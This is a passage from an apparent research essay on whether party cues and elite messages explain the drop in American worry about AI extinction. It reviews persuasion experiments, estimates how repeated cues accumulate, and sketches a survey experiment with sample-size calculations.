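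- Suspicion: In three experiments, Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found that people followed their party much less when they heard that lobbyists or donors were behind its position. Republicans who think AI companies bought the White House's support should be harder to reassure.

Like AI catastrophe, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) is a technical and unfamiliar topic. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, people saw messages from sources in their own party or the other one. An own-party source raised support for the technology only slightly, by 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in the source rose about three times as much.

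Outside surveys, messages from real politicians have had mixed effects. Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who wrote to their own constituents. The aim, as Kuipers explains in *The Effect of Politicians’ Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S*, was to learn whether a politician's reasoning persuades voters or they simply adopt the position. Voters often adopted the position, whether or not the legislator justified it.

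For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) spent $100,000 during the COVID-19 pandemic showing millions of YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump speaking favorably about the vaccine. They estimated that the campaign led to about 104,000 more vaccinations across 1,014 counties, or 103 per county. Assuming at least two million people saw the video, that is at most about one vaccination for every 20 viewers. If the video had no effect, an increase this large would still occur about 10% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

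*Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments in which partisan endorsements often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. Trump's endorsement raised it for some people and lowered it for others, while expert advice usually raised it and rarely divided people. AI executives may not have the same advantage as health officials, who had no product to sell.

### Messages about AI

The largest relevant experiment on AI tested its economic effects, not the danger of extinction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the American election of November 2024. About 3,300 of them read no statement. The others read one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation:

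- An optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- A pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- A balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0.

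The pessimistic statement had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one, but the question may have exaggerated the difference. A person won over by the optimistic statement might still want politicians to intervene, since the statement included a promise of policies in favor of AI. The optimistic statement had a clearer effect on the reasons people gave for their answers, raising the share who gave pro-market arguments by 8.3 points.

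The statements also reduced disagreement. The optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the warnings about jobs mostly affected optimists. Left-wing and right-wing respondents reacted similarly. Zaller's model predicts this when nothing marks a message as partisan, and Battiston and colleagues named neither a party nor a real leader. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a political argument about AI, but not how they would respond if it came from Trump or Harris.

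None of the statements made people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues offered everyone a choice of petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each cut the share willing to sign one by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic statement made no significant difference. A message can evidently change what people want from the government without making the issue more urgent to them.

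About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy preferences. The follow-up groups had only about 750 people each, so a comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about five points. The follow-up could therefore have missed an effect half the size of the original 6.7 points. Trump also won an election between the two surveys, which may have outweighed any lasting effect of reading a few paragraphs from a fictional politician.

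*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports an earlier, preregistered experiment that randomly varied the content and source of media messages about AI in a representative American survey, then measured support for regulating AI. This design can separate the effect of a speaker from the effect of an argument. But the messages dealt with racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of language models, so the experiment does not address fear of extinction either.

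### Could such effects produce a nine-point fall?

In the polls, the national share worried about extinction fell by about nine points between 2023 and early 2025, and so did the share of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The table compares the effects in four of the studies. For the studies that used scales, a point is one hundredth of the scale, so a one-point effect doesn't mean that 1% of people changed sides.

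| Study | Cue or message | Effect | Did everyone receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slothuus and Bisgaard | Own party reversed its position | About 15 points | No |
| Nemčok and colleagues | Own party cut a benefit | About 9 points | No |
| *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* | Source from own party, not the other party | About 4 points | Yes |
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic or pessimistic statement from an invented politician | −2.6 or +6.7 points | Yes |

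As the last column shows, these figures cover different groups. The Danish and Finnish figures are averages for all of a party's voters, including those who missed the news. Survey experiments measure the effect on people who have just read the message, and Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. If only 40% of the public had seen the same statements in ordinary life, the effects would have shrunk to about −1 point and +2.7 points (0.40 × −2.6 and 0.40 × 6.7).

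Party cues could plausibly explain the Republican fall. The fall was about 60% as large as the Danish effect, and the cues had two years to take effect. But the Danish parties announced a specific change that affected people's incomes, whereas many Republicans still don't know what Trump's priority on AI is.

The national fall in worry about extinction is much harder to explain this way. If reassurance had reached only Republicans, and they made up a third of adults, their concern would have had to drop by 27 points, almost twice the Danish effect, to lower the national figure by nine. The fall also seems to have occurred in both parties, so cues could explain it only if both sides accepted the same message or warnings faded for everyone.

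Repetition could make a weak message more powerful. Suppose that hearing a reassurance once lowers concern by 2 points, and that half of the effect survives until the next time. The total is 2 points after one exposure, 3 after two and 3.5 after three, and it never exceeds 4. In general:

Largest total effect = effect of one exposure ÷ (1 − share that survives until the next)

If three quarters survived, the limit would be 8 points. A message as weak as the optimistic statement could produce a nine-point fall only if about 71% of its effect survived each time (1 − 2.6 ÷ 9) and everyone kept hearing it.

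How much of the effect persists therefore matters as much as its initial size. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) showed people party cues and found that about half of the effect remained three days later. They also cite an experiment in which about half of the effect of newspaper opinion pieces lasted up to a month. Cues may fade faster than arguments because people take them in with less thought. A president can offset this fading by repeating a line every few days, but Vance's speech in Paris was a single event.

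The balanced statement, which gave both sides of the argument about jobs, raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, while the other two effects average only about 2 points. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that opposing arguments do not necessarily cancel out. When the executives warned and Trump replied in September 2026, the warning might have had more effect on people who also heard his reply.

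Experiments can also understate leaders' influence. By the time researchers test a famous statement, many participants have already heard it, and hearing it again changes little. Slothuus and Bisgaard also suspect that experiments underestimate parties' influence. They base this on the opinion shifts they observed outside experiments, which lasted and were at least as large as those in many experiments.

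### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured fear of extinction after a warning or a reassurance from a named leader. An experiment to measure this would need to vary the speaker and the direction of the message separately. Barber and Pope's method could be used with Trump, who has both warned about AI and called fears of it a hoax. But his warning, from 2024, was apparently about deepfakes, so researchers would have to avoid presenting it as a warning about extinction, or find a better quotation.

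To test cues from executives, researchers could attribute both Amodei's warning and Huang's claim that the risks are overblown to "the head of a leading technology company", which accurately describes both men. Other participants would read the same words without a speaker, and a control group would read nothing about AI. Comparing the attributed and unattributed versions would show how much the speaker adds to the argument's effect.

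YouGov's extinction question would be the best measure because its past results provide a baseline. Researchers could also ask whether people agree with the 2023 extinction statement. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Researchers should ask people for their party and past vote before showing them any message, so that the message can't affect those answers.

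The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 7.84 ÷ d²

Here p is the share who are worried. If p is 50% and the effect is four percentage points, n is 2,450 people per group within each party. Testing a warning and a reassurance from Trump against a control group would therefore require 7,350 Republicans and as many Democrats, or 14,700 people in all. Adding the executives' two messages would bring the total to 24,500, and the versions without a speaker would require more.

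The researchers would then ask the extinction question again after a few days and after a month, preferably in a survey that seemed unrelated. If only half of a four-point effect remained, they would need 9,800 people per group to detect it, four times as many as at the start. Repeating the message to some participants each week could make a lasting effect easier to detect, and would also show whether the effects accumulate. Another group could receive a warning and a reassurance together, as the public did in September 2026.
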